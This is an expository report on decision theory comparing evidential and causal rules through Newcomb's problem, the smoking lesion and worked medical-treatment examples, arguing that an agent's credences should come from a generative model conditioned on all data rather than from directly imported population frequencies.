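# Conditioning on All Observed Data in Decision Theory: Generative Models, Population Frequencies, and the Newcomb and Smoking Lesion Problems

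## The two decision rules and the two example problems

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when it is unsure of their outcomes. In most versions, the agent weights the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. These versions differ in which probabilities they use. Some use the probability of an outcome given that the agent performs the act, while others use the probability that the act will bring the outcome about. The two probabilities are equal in most everyday choices, but philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about the few cases where they differ.

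An agent often has records of other people's circumstances, actions and outcomes, such as patient charts or cancer statistics, that it can use to set its probabilities. The quick way is to adopt the frequencies in the records directly, which this report calls importing frequencies. For example, if 27.5% of the smokers in the records developed cancer, the agent takes 27.5% as its own probability of cancer if it smokes. The slower way is to write one probability model that covers both the records and the agent's own case, and then condition on everything the agent has observed. Some defenders of the first school think that its best-known failures come from importing frequencies, and that the rule itself is sound.

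### Conditional probability and expected utility

A credence is an agent's degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1. A frequency is the counted share of a population that has some trait. An agent's credence can differ from the frequency even when the agent knows the frequency. Suppose 10% of a town's residents are left-handed, and Anna has just watched a resident sign a form with his left hand. Her credence that he is left-handed should be far above 10%, because she knows more about him than that he lives there. A credence should be conditional on everything the agent knows, a principle philosophers call the requirement of total evidence.

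The conditional probability of B given A is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A), provided P(A) > 0.

The conditional probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that belongs to possibilities in which B is also true. This definition does not refer to causes or time. For example, a wet street raises the probability that it rained overnight, even though the wet street did not cause the rain.

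Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by credence. Schwarz's *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. She notices that she does better not to study whether she is going to pass (5 against 1) or fail (−2 against −8), so she decides not to study.

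Her mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed while she compares the acts. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. The probabilities she uses as weights have to depend on the act, and the two schools disagree about which kind of dependence matters.

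### Evidential and causal decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on one's performing it:

EU_EDT(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose effects have the highest expected utility. For a causal decision theorist the dependence of outcome on act must be "causal rather than merely evidential", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. One common way to write the rule borrows a symbol from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

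EU_CDT(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o).

Here do(a) means setting the act to a from outside, which cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, air pressure affects both a barometer's needle and the weather, so a low reading is evidence of a coming storm, and P(storm | low reading) is high. But if someone opens the case and pushes the needle down, the chance of a storm doesn't change, so P(storm | do(low reading)) equals P(storm).

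When such a common cause lies behind an act and an outcome, statisticians call it a confounder. It makes the two correlated even if the act has no effect on the outcome at all. Suppose a single confounder C accounts for all of that extra correlation, and the act does not affect C. The two probabilities then break down as follows:

P(o | a) = Σ P(c | a) × P(o | a, c)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(c) × P(o | a, c)

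Both sums run over the values c of the confounder, and they differ only in the weights. The first weights each value by its probability given the act, so the act counts as evidence about the confounder. The second weights each value by its probability before the agent considered acting.

Philosophers often state CDT without Pearl's symbol. They list states of the world that the act cannot influence, then average the utilities over those states, weighting each state by its unconditional credence. According to Schwarz, EDT and CDT can both use this sum as long as the states are independent of the acts. EDT requires probabilistic independence, where P(state | act) = P(state), while CDT requires causal independence.

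EDT is attractively economical. Its formula needs credences and utilities but no concept of cause, which Bertrand Russell wanted to remove from the philosophical vocabulary. Its critics think this omission is its flaw. An agent who follows EDT picks the act that would be the best news to learn about, even if the act doesn't cause what makes the news good. The philosopher David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT amounts to an irrational policy of managing the news. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the charge but think Lewis used the wrong example, Newcomb's problem, to support it.

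### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented Newcomb's problem in 1960. A player faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a very reliable predictor forecast her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. The player knows all this and wants as much money as she can get. The predictor is a demon in some versions and a superintelligent AI named Omega in others, such as the one in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the web forum LessWrong.

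| | Opaque box holds the million | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility be proportional to money, and suppose the player is 95% confident that the predictor has foreseen whichever choice she makes. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so she should take one box. With these payoffs, one-boxing is worth more whenever her confidence exceeds 50.05%, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance.

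Under CDT she should take both boxes. Her choice cannot alter what is already in the box, so the probability p that it contains the million is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000.

One-boxers point out that nearly all past players who took one box left with a million, while nearly all who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that a friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the player to do well would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The player therefore already knows what a better-informed person would advise. Schwarz uses an analogy to give the two-boxer's answer to the evidence from past players. People choose between two buttons marked "blonde" and "dark", and anyone who presses the button that matches their own hair gets a million if they are blonde and a thousand if they are dark. Nearly everyone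 who presses "blonde" gets a million, but this gives a dark-haired person no reason to press it.

The analogy shows that a record of winners need not apply to the person reading it. It fits Newcomb's problem less well, because people know their hair colour before they press, while the player does not know what the predictor forecast. Philosophers have reached no consensus on the problem. Isaacs and Levinstein observe that followers of Functional Decision Theory and Cohesive Decision Theory, two newer rivals of EDT, also take one box. Critics of EDT have therefore looked for a case in which more people share their intuition.

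### The smoking lesion

By the 1950s it was widely known that smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers. Instead of blaming smoking, tobacco companies promoted the explanation that a genetic disposition causes both the desire to smoke and the cancer. This was false, but philosophers kept it as a thought experiment. In Schwarz's version, from *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the agent believes that a gene variant causes smoking and cancer by separate mechanisms. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, but strongly prefers not to get cancer. Should she smoke? The problem is called the Smoking Lesion because many versions have a lesion instead of a gene.

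Some numbers make the problem definite. In a population, 20% of people have the lesion. Of those who have it 80% smoke, and of the rest 20% smoke. Cancer strikes 50% of the people with the lesion and 5% of the people without it, whether or not they smoke. The agent knows these figures and does not know whether she has the lesion. In a population of 1,000 the counts are these:

| | People | With cancer |
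|---|---|---|
| Lesion, smoke | 160 | 80 |
| Lesion, do not smoke | 40 | 20 |
| No lesion, smoke | 160 | 8 |
| No lesion, do not smoke | 640 | 32 |

Of the 320 smokers, 88 have cancer, a frequency of 27.5%. Of the 680 non-smokers, 52 have cancer, a frequency of about 7.65%. Smokers get cancer more than three and a half times as often, although smoking does not cause cancer in this problem. The whole gap comes from the lesion, the confounder, because half of the smokers have it and fewer than 6% of the non-smokers do.

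Now let the agent import these frequencies. Schwarz uses a scale on which smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer takes away 10. With the population's frequencies as her credences, EDT gives

smoke: 1 − 10 × 0.275 = −1.75

do not smoke: 0 − 10 × 0.0765 = −0.765

and she should not smoke. The verdict holds for any agent who minds cancer more than about five times as much as she enjoys smoking.

Under CDT, the lesion keeps its prior probability of 20% whichever act she considers. So P(cancer | do(smoke)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%, and the probability is also 14% if she doesn't smoke. Smoking is worth 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 and not smoking is worth −1.4, so she should smoke.

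This time the case against EDT looks strong. If all 320 smokers had abstained, the same 140 people in the thousand would have had cancer. An agent who follows EDT and abstains gives up something she enjoys to avoid bad news, without changing her health.

But the EDT formula requires P(cancer | I smoke), the agent's credence about her own case, and the calculation uses 27.5%, the cancer rate among other smokers. That rate is the right credence for someone who draws a smoker at random from the population and knows nothing else about them. EDT does not determine whether it is also right for a woman who knows how the lesion works and is deciding what to do.

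### The claim that the fault lies in the updating

Several posts on LessWrong, a forum where amateurs and researchers discuss rationality and AI, try to use this gap to defend EDT. One of them, *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?*, grants that the lesion is an unfortunate example, since smoking does cause cancer, but doubts that the argument against EDT works even if one accepts the premise.

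In "Evidential Decision Theory, Selection Bias, and Reference Classes", posted on 8 July 2013, the forum member Qiaochu_Yuan argued more specifically that the standard counterexamples to EDT are cases of bad Bayesian updating. Bayesian updating means moving from one's old credences to credences conditional on what one has learned. The naive agent imagines herself smoking and then treats herself as a random draw from everyone who smokes. She is not a random draw, because in the imagined situation she smokes because she is considering what would happen if she did. That information should screen off her smoking from its usual causes, meaning that once it is known, her smoking is no further evidence about those causes. Qiaochu_Yuan also gives an everyday example. People who throw away expensive things tend to be rich, but nobody should expect to find themselves rich after throwing away a good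 watch, because they would know why they had thrown it away.

The post is less convincing about which reference class to use, meaning the group whose frequencies one applies to an individual. It suggests something like sufficiently similar agents who acted in sufficiently similar circumstances, but doesn't say how similar is sufficient. Qiaochu_Yuan admits not knowing exactly what the class is, or what a more sophisticated EDT would look like. The post also mentions an older defence, in which the agent consults her own desire to smoke, but sets it aside as a patch on a more general problem. A later commenter who agreed with the post's arguments wrote that Qiaochu_Yuan had eventually retracted them. That report is second-hand, and the arguments still have to be judged on their merits.

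The second source is a comment under "Timelessness as a Conservative Extension of Causal Decision Theory", a LessWrong post of 28 May 2014 whose author has since deleted their account. The comment replies to a critic of EDT who saw three things an agent could do with the lesion data. She could condition only on people who reason as she does, which would leave her with no data. She could use the whole population and keep its correlations, which would give her the bad advice. Or she could use the whole population and break some of the correlations, but EDT gives no guidance on which ones to break.

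The commenter rejected the choice between the two rules, arguing that Bayesians such as E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who treated probability theory as an extension of logic, always condition on all the observed data. The agent's model, a joint probability distribution over the data and her own situation, determines whether a given piece of data is relevant. On this view, using the population's correlations unaltered is "blindly importing related historical data", and a model is wrong if it sets her own probabilities equal to the frequencies in whatever data set is available.

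This goes further than the 2013 post, in which Qiaochu_Yuan was still looking for the right group to copy frequencies from. The commenter needs no such group, because the agent discards no data. It also makes the advice depend on the model, so the same records can support opposite choices. The agent's credence in cancer given smoking is about 27.5% if the model treats her choice as having come about just as the other smokers' did, and 14% if it makes her choice independent of the lesion. The commenter considered it a virtue that EDT comes without a built-in model, while the critic took this as a sign that the hard thinking happens elsewhere, most naturally in a causal graph.

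Newcomb's problem limits how a defender of EDT can answer the smoking lesion problem. An agent who discarded every correlation between people's acts and their circumstances would smoke, as most people think she should, but she would also lose her reason to take one box, which was the correlation between players' choices and the predictor's forecasts. A defender who wants EDT to recommend both smoking and one-boxing needs a model that drops the correlation between smoking and the lesion but keeps the one between choices and forecasts, and needs a reason for that model other than the recommendations it gives.

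## One probability model for the records and the agent's own case

To keep one correlation and drop another, an agent needs beliefs about how people's acts, including her own, came about. A generative model makes those beliefs explicit and links the records to her own case through unknown parameters. Statisticians use such models to choose medical treatments, and their examples show the method without the distractions of lesions and predictors.

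### From a prior to a prediction

A patient with high blood pressure wonders whether she will recover from an illness without treatment. She has records of 200 untreated patients with high blood pressure, 50 of whom recovered. Applying that frequency to her own case gives her a credence of 25% that she will recover.

To use a model instead, she supposes that all these patients, herself included, have the same unknown chance θ of recovering. Suppose her prior, which is her distribution for θ before she looks at the records, is uniform from 0 to 1. The likelihood, which is the probability of the records given θ, is proportional to θ^50 × (1 − θ)^150. She multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales to get the posterior, her distribution for θ after seeing the records. The average of θ over the posterior is 51/202, or 25.2%, which is the posterior predictive probability of her own recovery.

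With 200 records, the posterior predictive probability barely differs from the frequency. With only two records and no recoveries, the frequency would be 0 and the posterior predictive probability 25%. But small samples are a minor reason to prefer the model. The larger reason is that the agent may differ from the people in the records in how she comes to act, and a model with a single shared chance cannot represent that difference.

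A fuller model does. Let cᵢ, aᵢ and oᵢ be the circumstances, act and outcome of person i in the records, and let c, a and o be the agent's own. D stands for all the records and θ for all the parameters. The joint distribution is

P(θ, D, c, a, o) = P(θ) × Πᵢ [P(cᵢ | θ) × P(aᵢ | cᵢ, θ) × P(oᵢ | aᵢ, cᵢ, θ)] × P(c | θ) × Q(a | c, θ) × P(o | a, c, θ).

P(θ) is the prior. Modellers usually assign independent priors to the parameters for the circumstances, the acts and the outcomes, as Oganisian (2025) does in *Untangling Sample and Population Level Estimands in Bayesian Causal Computation*. With independent priors, learning how doctors decide whom to treat does not by itself change the agent's beliefs about how well the treatment works.

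The product over i is the likelihood. Factoring each case's joint probability into circumstances, then act, then outcome requires no assumption, because every joint distribution of three variables factors that way. The substantive assumption is that someone who knew θ would learn nothing about one person's case from another's.

The last three factors describe the agent's own case. P(c | θ) places her in the same population as the people in the records, at least until she considers her act. P(o | a, c, θ) represents the assumption that the act affects her as it affects others in the same circumstances. Both factors rest on a judgement of exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases does not affect their joint probability. Q(a | c, θ) is the choice model, which describes how her act comes about. It is written with Q because it may differ from P(aᵢ | cᵢ, θ), the factor for other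 people's acts.

The agent now conditions on what she has observed and averages over what she has not. In the formulas below, ∝ means "equal after rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1":

P(θ | D) ∝ P(θ) × P(D | θ)

P(c, θ | a, D) ∝ P(θ | D) × P(c | θ) × Q(a | c, θ)

P(o | a, D) = ∫ Σ P(o | a, c, θ) × P(c, θ | a, D) dθ, where the sum runs over c.

The last line is the credence that the EDT formula requires. The agent computes it from every record. The choice model enters only in the second line, where her act may be evidence about her circumstances.

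### Aspirin and longer headaches

*Position* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) applies the method to a simulated survey of people who chose their own dose of aspirin. In the simulation, a headache that is 1% more severe leads people to take about 1.5% more aspirin and lasts about 2.68% longer at any given dose. Taking 1% more aspirin shortens a headache of a given severity by about 1%.

Yet in the survey, higher doses go with longer headaches. The equations imply that someone who took 1% more aspirin than another person had, on average, a headache about 0.61% more severe. The extra severity adds 2.68 × 0.61, or about 1.63%, to the duration, while the extra aspirin subtracts only 1%, so the headache lasts about 0.63% longer. An agent who applied this relationship to her own case would conclude that she should not take aspirin.

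Mlodozeniec and colleagues replace it with what they call a twin model, which has two copies of severity, dose and duration, one for the surveyed people and one for a person who is assigned a dose. They assume that severity has the same distribution in both copies, and that a headache of a given severity responds to a given dose in the same way. They change only the factor for the dose, which depends on severity in the survey. In the notation above, Q puts all its probability on the assigned dose, however bad the headache is.

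Under this model the expected duration is inversely proportional to the dose. Assigning 10% more aspirin shortens the headache by about 9%, whereas people in the survey who took 10% more had headaches about 6% longer. The agent still needs the survey to learn what aspirin does to headaches of equal severity, and how severe headaches tend to be. But she does not assume that her own dose is determined in the same way as the others' doses were.

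### The same 850 patients under two models

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, give a general recipe for such models. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and has four steps:

1. Draw the graph for the people in the records, one copy per person.
2. Give each variable a parameter that governs its distribution given its direct causes.
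3. Draw the graph once more for the new case, fix the treatment at the value under consideration, and erase every arrow into it.
4. Link each parameter to the matching variable in the new case, except the parameter that governed treatment.

The resulting joint distribution has three factors:

P(θ) × P(D | θ) × P(c, o | θ, a).

This is the earlier formula without Q, because Lattimore and Rohde model the new treatment as a constant with no probability distribution. The shared parameters express the assumption that intervening changes only how the treatment comes about. Researchers disagree about whether a method that begins with a causal graph still counts as probability theory alone.

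Lattimore and Rohde try the recipe on a table of 850 patients and leave the variables abstract. Suppose the outcome is recovery and the third variable is blood pressure.

| Blood pressure | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | No | 200 | 50 | 25% |
| High | Yes | 360 | 180 | 50% |
| Normal | No | 250 | 200 | 80% |
| Normal | Yes | 40 | 36 | 90% |

Treated patients recovered more often in both groups. But in the whole population they recovered slightly less often, at 54% (216 of 400) compared with about 56% (250 of 450) for untreated patients. This reversal, an instance of Simpson's paradox, happens because 90% of the treated patients had high blood pressure, which is associated with poor recovery, compared with only 44% of the untreated patients.

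Suppose first that doctors measured blood pressure before treatment and treated mainly the patients with high readings. Blood pressure is then a common cause of treatment and recovery, and the recipe erases the arrow from blood pressure to treatment in the new case. The new patient has high blood pressure with probability 560/850 whichever treatment she gets. With probabilities taken straight from the counts, her chances of recovery are

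treated: 0.50 × 560/850 + 0.90 × 290/850 ≈ 0.636

untreated: 0.25 × 560/850 + 0.80 × 290/850 ≈ 0.438.

She should take the treatment. With uniform priors in place of raw counts, Lattimore and Rohde get 0.630 and 0.439, so the prior hardly matters with this many records.

Now suppose that doctors measured blood pressure after treatment, and that the treatment raises it. No arrow runs into treatment, so none has to be erased. The new patient's blood pressure must respond to treatment as the other patients' did, so she has a 90% chance of high blood pressure if treated and a 44% chance if not. Averaging over these values gives back the raw rates, 0.54 and 0.556, and uniform priors give 0.539 and 0.555. *Bayesian estimation of causal effects from observational categorical data* (2025) states the general rule that when there is no variable to adjust for, the distribution under intervention equals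 the observed one. On these figures the patient should decline the treatment, though the difference is less than two percentage points.

The same 850 records support opposite choices. More records would not show which choice is right, because a graph that links all three variables is compatible with any joint distribution of them, whichever way its arrows run. The agent has to know something else, such as whether the doctors took the measurement before treatment, when it could have influenced the decision to treat, or afterwards, when it could not.

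A modeller who gets this wrong can hide a real effect as easily as invent a false one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the example of prostaglandins, substances in the body through which aspirin relieves pain. A model in which their level is independent of the aspirin dose would omit the main way aspirin works.

### Three models of the agent's own choice

Lattimore and Rohde's recipe always erases the arrows into the new treatment. EDT does not require this, so an agent who follows it needs a view on Q. Consider again the version of the table in which blood pressure is a common cause, and suppose a new patient does not know her blood pressure.

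Her treatment may be decided in the same way as the treatments in the records. Suppose that her doctor has measured her blood pressure without telling her the result, and prescribes just as the other doctors did. Then Q(a | c, θ) is the same as P(aᵢ | cᵢ, θ), and being treated raises the probability that she has high blood pressure from 66% to 90%. Her chance of recovery is 54% given treatment and 56% given none, so it is correct to apply the frequencies in the records to her. (Strictly, her treatment is also part of an 851st record, which shifts the parameter estimates very slightly.) But this patient is predicting her treatment, not choosing it. She could use the same model for her own choice only if she believed that her blood pressure influences her decision as strongly as it influenced the doctors' decisions.

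Alternatively, something unrelated to her blood pressure, such as a coin toss in a randomised trial, may determine whether she takes the treatment. Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, describes people who take a product because an experimenter pays them to, whereas ordinary buyers take it out of concern for their health. The payment is independent of that concern, so taking the product is no longer evidence of concern for one's health. Similarly, Q then does not depend on c for the patient, and her chances of recovery are 63.6% with treatment and 43.8% without, as in Lattimore and Rohde's calculation.

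The hard case is an agent who deliberates, because nobody imposes the act on her, but she need not decide as the people in the records did. The statistician Philip Dawid distinguishes the treatment a person intends to take from the treatment actually applied. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) explains that the two coincide when people are left to themselves, while an experimenter can apply a treatment whatever the person intended. A person's intention may reveal something about her health even if the experimenter overrides it. An agent who decides for herself does what she intends, so her act can reveal the same thing. It reveals nothing new only if she already knows what her intention would reveal.

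When an agent deliberates, her circumstances can therefore be more weakly linked to her act than they are in the records. Mlodozeniec and colleagues allow for such links with "soft" interventions. For example, if a health department recommended higher doses of aspirin, people with worse headaches would still take more than others, but the relationship between severity and dose would change. Similarly, the patient's symptoms might slightly influence her decision, so that she has a 55% chance of choosing treatment if her blood pressure is high and a 45% chance if it is normal. The same formula then gives the last row below.

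| How the patient's act comes about | Recovery if treated | Recovery if untreated |
|---|---|---|
| As in the records | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| Independently of her blood pressure | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| By deliberation weakly linked to her blood pressure | 61.9% | 46.3% |

A weak link between the patient's choice and her blood pressure changes the probabilities but not the decision. Under EDT, she should decline only if she thinks her choice tracks her blood pressure almost as closely as the doctors' choices did.

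Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, avoids the problem by giving the agent's act no probability. His example is deciding whether to take two aspirins for his own headache. He assigns one distribution to the headache's duration if he takes them and another if he doesn't, uses data on suitably similar people to estimate each, and picks the act whose distribution he prefers. Because he uses no Q, he doesn't have to ask what his act is evidence for. This works well for a doctor or a patient who regards the choice as free, but it is less help to a follower of EDT, because a conditional probability defined as a ratio requires the act to have a probability above zero.

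In their 1994 paper *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek think that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is about whether the agent conditions on an event or on an action that brings the event about. Schwarz reads them as saying that everyone should calculate expected utility from conditional probabilities, and that the two schools don't disagree about rational choice. If that is right, the dispute is about the choice model, but this would not tell a deliberating agent which choice model to adopt.

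### When conditioning and intervening agree

The table suggests that conditioning on an act and setting it from outside give the same answer when the act is not evidence about anything relevant. This can be proved, and the proof also gives the size of any difference between the two answers.

Let e be everything the agent knows before she acts, the records included. Let u be everything she does not know that bears on the outcome, such as her own blood pressure and the values of the parameters. Assume that her act affects neither e nor u, that e and u together include every common cause of the act and the outcome, and that the act has some probability above zero whatever u is. The two probabilities then break down as they did for a single confounder, with u in its place:

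P(o | a, e) = Σ P(u | a, e) × P(o | a, u, e)

P(o | do(a), e) = Σ P(u | e) × P(o | a, u, e).

Again only the weights differ, because once u and e are fixed it makes no difference to the outcome how the act came about. By Bayes' theorem, P(u | a, e) = P(u | e) × P(a | u, e) / P(a | e). Substituting this into the first line and subtracting the second gives

P(o | a, e) − P(o | do(a), e) = Σ P(u | e) × [P(a | u, e) / P(a | e) − 1] × P(o | a, u, e).

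Since P(a | e) is the average of P(a | u, e) over u, the right-hand side is a covariance divided by P(a | e):

P(o | a, e) − P(o | do(a), e) = Cov[P(a | u, e), P(o | a, u, e)] / P(a | e).

The covariance is positive if the circumstances that make the act more likely also tend to make the outcome more likely given the act, and negative if they tend to make the outcome less likely given the act. The two probabilities are equal exactly when the covariance is zero.

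It is zero if P(a | u, e) is the same for every u, so that the agent's evidence screens off her act from everything unknown that matters to the outcome. It is also zero if P(o | a, u, e) is the same for every u, so that the unknowns make no difference to the outcome once she has chosen. Otherwise it is zero only if the terms happen to cancel.

In the patient example, if treatment arises as in the records, high blood pressure makes treatment more likely and recovery less likely. The covariance in the formula is about −0.045, and dividing it by the 47% probability of treatment gives −0.096, the gap between 54.0% and 63.6%. If the patient reads her own blood pressure, the gap disappears under all three choice models. With a high reading, her chance of recovery under each model is 50% with treatment and 25% without.

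This condition concerns the agent's own case and is easy to confuse with a condition on the records. Dawid considers the assumption that the outcome is independent of the regime given the treatment, so that patients who receive a treatment fare equally well whether they got it in the usual way or somebody imposed it. If this holds, the agent can take the effect of treatment directly from the frequencies, but Dawid warns that the assumption is often hard to justify. It fails for the 850 patients when blood pressure is a common cause of treatment and recovery. But a new patient whose act is independent of her blood pressure still has a 63.6% chance of recovery, whether she conditions on treatment or imagines someone imposing it. EDT and CDT therefore both recommend treatment, and neither should use the 54% frequency.

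### Hidden variables and the prior

These calculations used blood pressure records. Suppose instead that nobody measured blood pressure. The agent knows only that 216 of 400 treated patients and 250 of 450 untreated patients recovered, and she suspects that some hidden variable influenced who got the treatment.

To find the recovery rate if everyone were treated, she needs the rate r at which the 450 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment. The overall rate would then be (216 + 450r)/850, which ranges from 25% if r is 0 to 78% if r is 1. To find the recovery rate if nobody were treated, she needs the rate s at which the 400 treated patients would have recovered without treatment. The overall rate would then be (250 + 400s)/850, which ranges from 29% if s is 0 to 76% if s is 1.

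If doctors chose which patients to treat by blood pressure, as in the table, r is 72% and s is 31%, and these values reproduce the 63.6% and 43.8% that favour treatment. If the two groups of patients were alike, r is 54% and s is 56%, and the raw rates need no adjustment. Two agents whose priors centre on these different values will choose differently. A million more records in the same proportions would not resolve their disagreement, because no untreated patient's record shows how she would have fared with treatment.

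Lattimore and Rohde make the general point that the records determine the joint frequencies of treatment and outcome, while the decision depends on the outcome frequencies under intervention. With enough data, the agent can estimate the joint frequencies as precisely as she likes. But her credences about the interventional frequencies given the joint ones come entirely from her prior, and if she considers the two independent, she learns nothing from the records about the effect of treatment. Statisticians call such an effect non-identifiable. Lattimore and Rohde (2019) note in a shorter paper, *Causal inference with Bayes rule*, that the records may still provide useful bounds. In this example, the bounds for the two acts overlap too much to rank them.

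The same problem arises in machine learning. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) presents this section's construction, using a prior over whole data-generating processes, and notes that enough data would narrow the posterior to a single process only if the effect is identifiable. *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) describes neural networks trained to output posterior predictive probabilities under intervention. One of them, Do-PFN, receives no causal graph and learns from simulated causal models drawn from a broad prior that includes non-identifiable cases. When the data don't determine an effect, its answer has to depend on which simulations its designers chose. A later network, Use What You Know, accepts partial information about which variables cause which others.

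Nobody observes the same patient both with and without treatment, so the correlation between the two outcomes cannot be estimated from the records. Oganisian shows that this correlation matters for estimating how much a particular patient in the sample gained from treatment, but not for estimating the average effect in the population. An agent who maximises expected utility can also ignore the correlation, because she needs only the probability of each outcome under each act.

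Nor does every hidden confounder prevent an answer. Suppose that a treatment works entirely by changing some measured quantity m, and that the hidden variable affects treatment and outcome but does not affect m directly. Lattimore and Rohde show that their method then agrees, given enough records, with a formula of Pearl's known as the front-door rule:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(m | a) × [Σ P(a′) × P(o | a′, m)],

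where the outer sum runs over m and the inner sum over every possible treatment a′. The records supply each term, although nobody has measured the confounder.

An agent who suspects a hidden variable can include it in her model and see how far her answer depends on the prior, but she can't do this for a variable she hasn't thought of. Mlodozeniec and colleagues suggest that people in the aspirin survey may have based their dose partly on whether they had a fever, and that a fever may indicate a type of headache on which aspirin works differently. A model with severity as the only confounder would then give a misleading estimate of aspirin's effect. More survey data would make that estimate more precise without making it correct.

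## When population frequencies apply to a new individual

Suppose an agent has an illness and has records of 100 earlier patients, 70 of whom recovered from it. The rules of probability do not require her to be about 70% confident that she will recover. They also allow 10%, provided her other credences are consistent with it. She needs a further judgement that links her case to the others, and the most important such judgement is exchangeability.

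### De Finetti's theorem and the 101st case

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the idea of exchangeability between 1928 and 1930, and used it in *La prévision* (1937) to connect degrees of belief with observed frequencies. According to Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*, the subjective theory of probability could gain acceptance among statisticians only once it had this connection.

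An agent regards a set of cases as exchangeable if her credence in any pattern of results depends only on how many cases succeed, not on which ones. For three patients, she must give "the first two recover and the third does not" the same credence as "the last two recover and the first does not". Exchangeable cases need not be independent. If she thought they were independent, with chances she already knew, she would learn nothing about the 101st result from the first 100.

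De Finetti's representation theorem concerns yes-or-no cases that could continue without limit. If an agent regards them as exchangeable, her credences match those of someone who thinks that the cases are independent and share one chance θ of success, but who is unsure what θ is. In symbols, some distribution μ for θ satisfies

P(these r cases succeed and those n − r fail) = ∫ θ^r × (1 − θ)^(n − r) dμ(θ).

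Here θ is also the frequency that the results would approach in the long run. An agent who judges the patients exchangeable can therefore use a model with an unknown shared chance, even if she doubts that any physical chance exists. Fortini and Petrone (2024) review a long tradition in Bayesian statistics that also starts from predictions about observable cases.

For a limited number of cases, the theorem holds only approximately. Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both. The two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. But if the first ball is red, the second must be black, which no mixture of independent draws could guarantee.

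To get a number for the 101st patient, the agent also needs a prior for θ. If the prior is uniform and r of m cases have succeeded, the probability that the next one succeeds is (r + 1)/(m + 2), a result called Laplace's rule of succession. Zabell (1989) derives it as a ratio of two integrals:

∫ θ^(r + 1) × (1 − θ)^(m − r) dθ / ∫ θ^r × (1 − θ)^(m − r) dθ = (r + 1)/(m + 2).

This result can also be derived without calculus. Suppose we pick θ at random between 0 and 1, then pick another random number in the same range for each patient and count the patient as recovered if that number is below θ. After 100 patients, the 101 points, including θ, divide the range into 102 gaps. The next number is equally likely to fall in any gap. If 70 patients have recovered, 71 of the gaps are below θ, so the probability that the next patient recovers is 71/102, or 69.6%. *An elegant proof of Laplace's rule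 of succession*, a LessWrong post, gives the same figures for marbles drawn from a bag and explains that the result is slightly below 70% because the uniform prior is centred on 50%.

A stronger prior can move the credence much further from the observed frequency. Lindley (1982), in *The Role of Randomization in Inference*, imagines 20 births in a row that are all boys and 20 tosses of a thumb tack that all land point up. In both cases, the rule of succession gives 21/22, or about 95%, for the next one. Lindley's own credence was nearly 1 for the tack but only a little over 0.51 for another boy, because the share of boys among births is known to be stable at around 51%. A prior worth 10,000 earlier births at that rate would give 51.1%. So "70 of 100" supports a credence near 70% only if the agent judges her case exchangeable with the others and had no strong opinion about the rate beforehand.

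### Exchangeable in some respects and not in others

Lindley and Novick (1981), in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, hold that statistical inference goes from data to a new unit, such as the next patient, and that standard methods tend to neglect how the two are connected. They call units exchangeable in X given Y = y if, supposing they all have Y = y, the probability of a sequence of their X values doesn't depend on its order. People can therefore be exchangeable in one respect and not in another. If a new unit with Y = y is exchangeable in X with the recorded units that have Y = y, and there is plenty of data, the frequency of X among those recorded units is the right credence for the new one.

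Suppose that 20% of the people in a city have a disease, and a medical test is positive for 80% of them and for 30% of everyone else. Of those who test positive, 0.16/(0.16 + 0.24) = 40% have the disease. Another resident who tests positive can use that figure as their own probability of disease, but a visitor from a city where half the population has the disease cannot. If the test works the same way on everybody, her test result is still exchangeable with the residents' results given disease status, so she can keep the 80% and the 30%. Using her own city's disease rate, she gets 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%.

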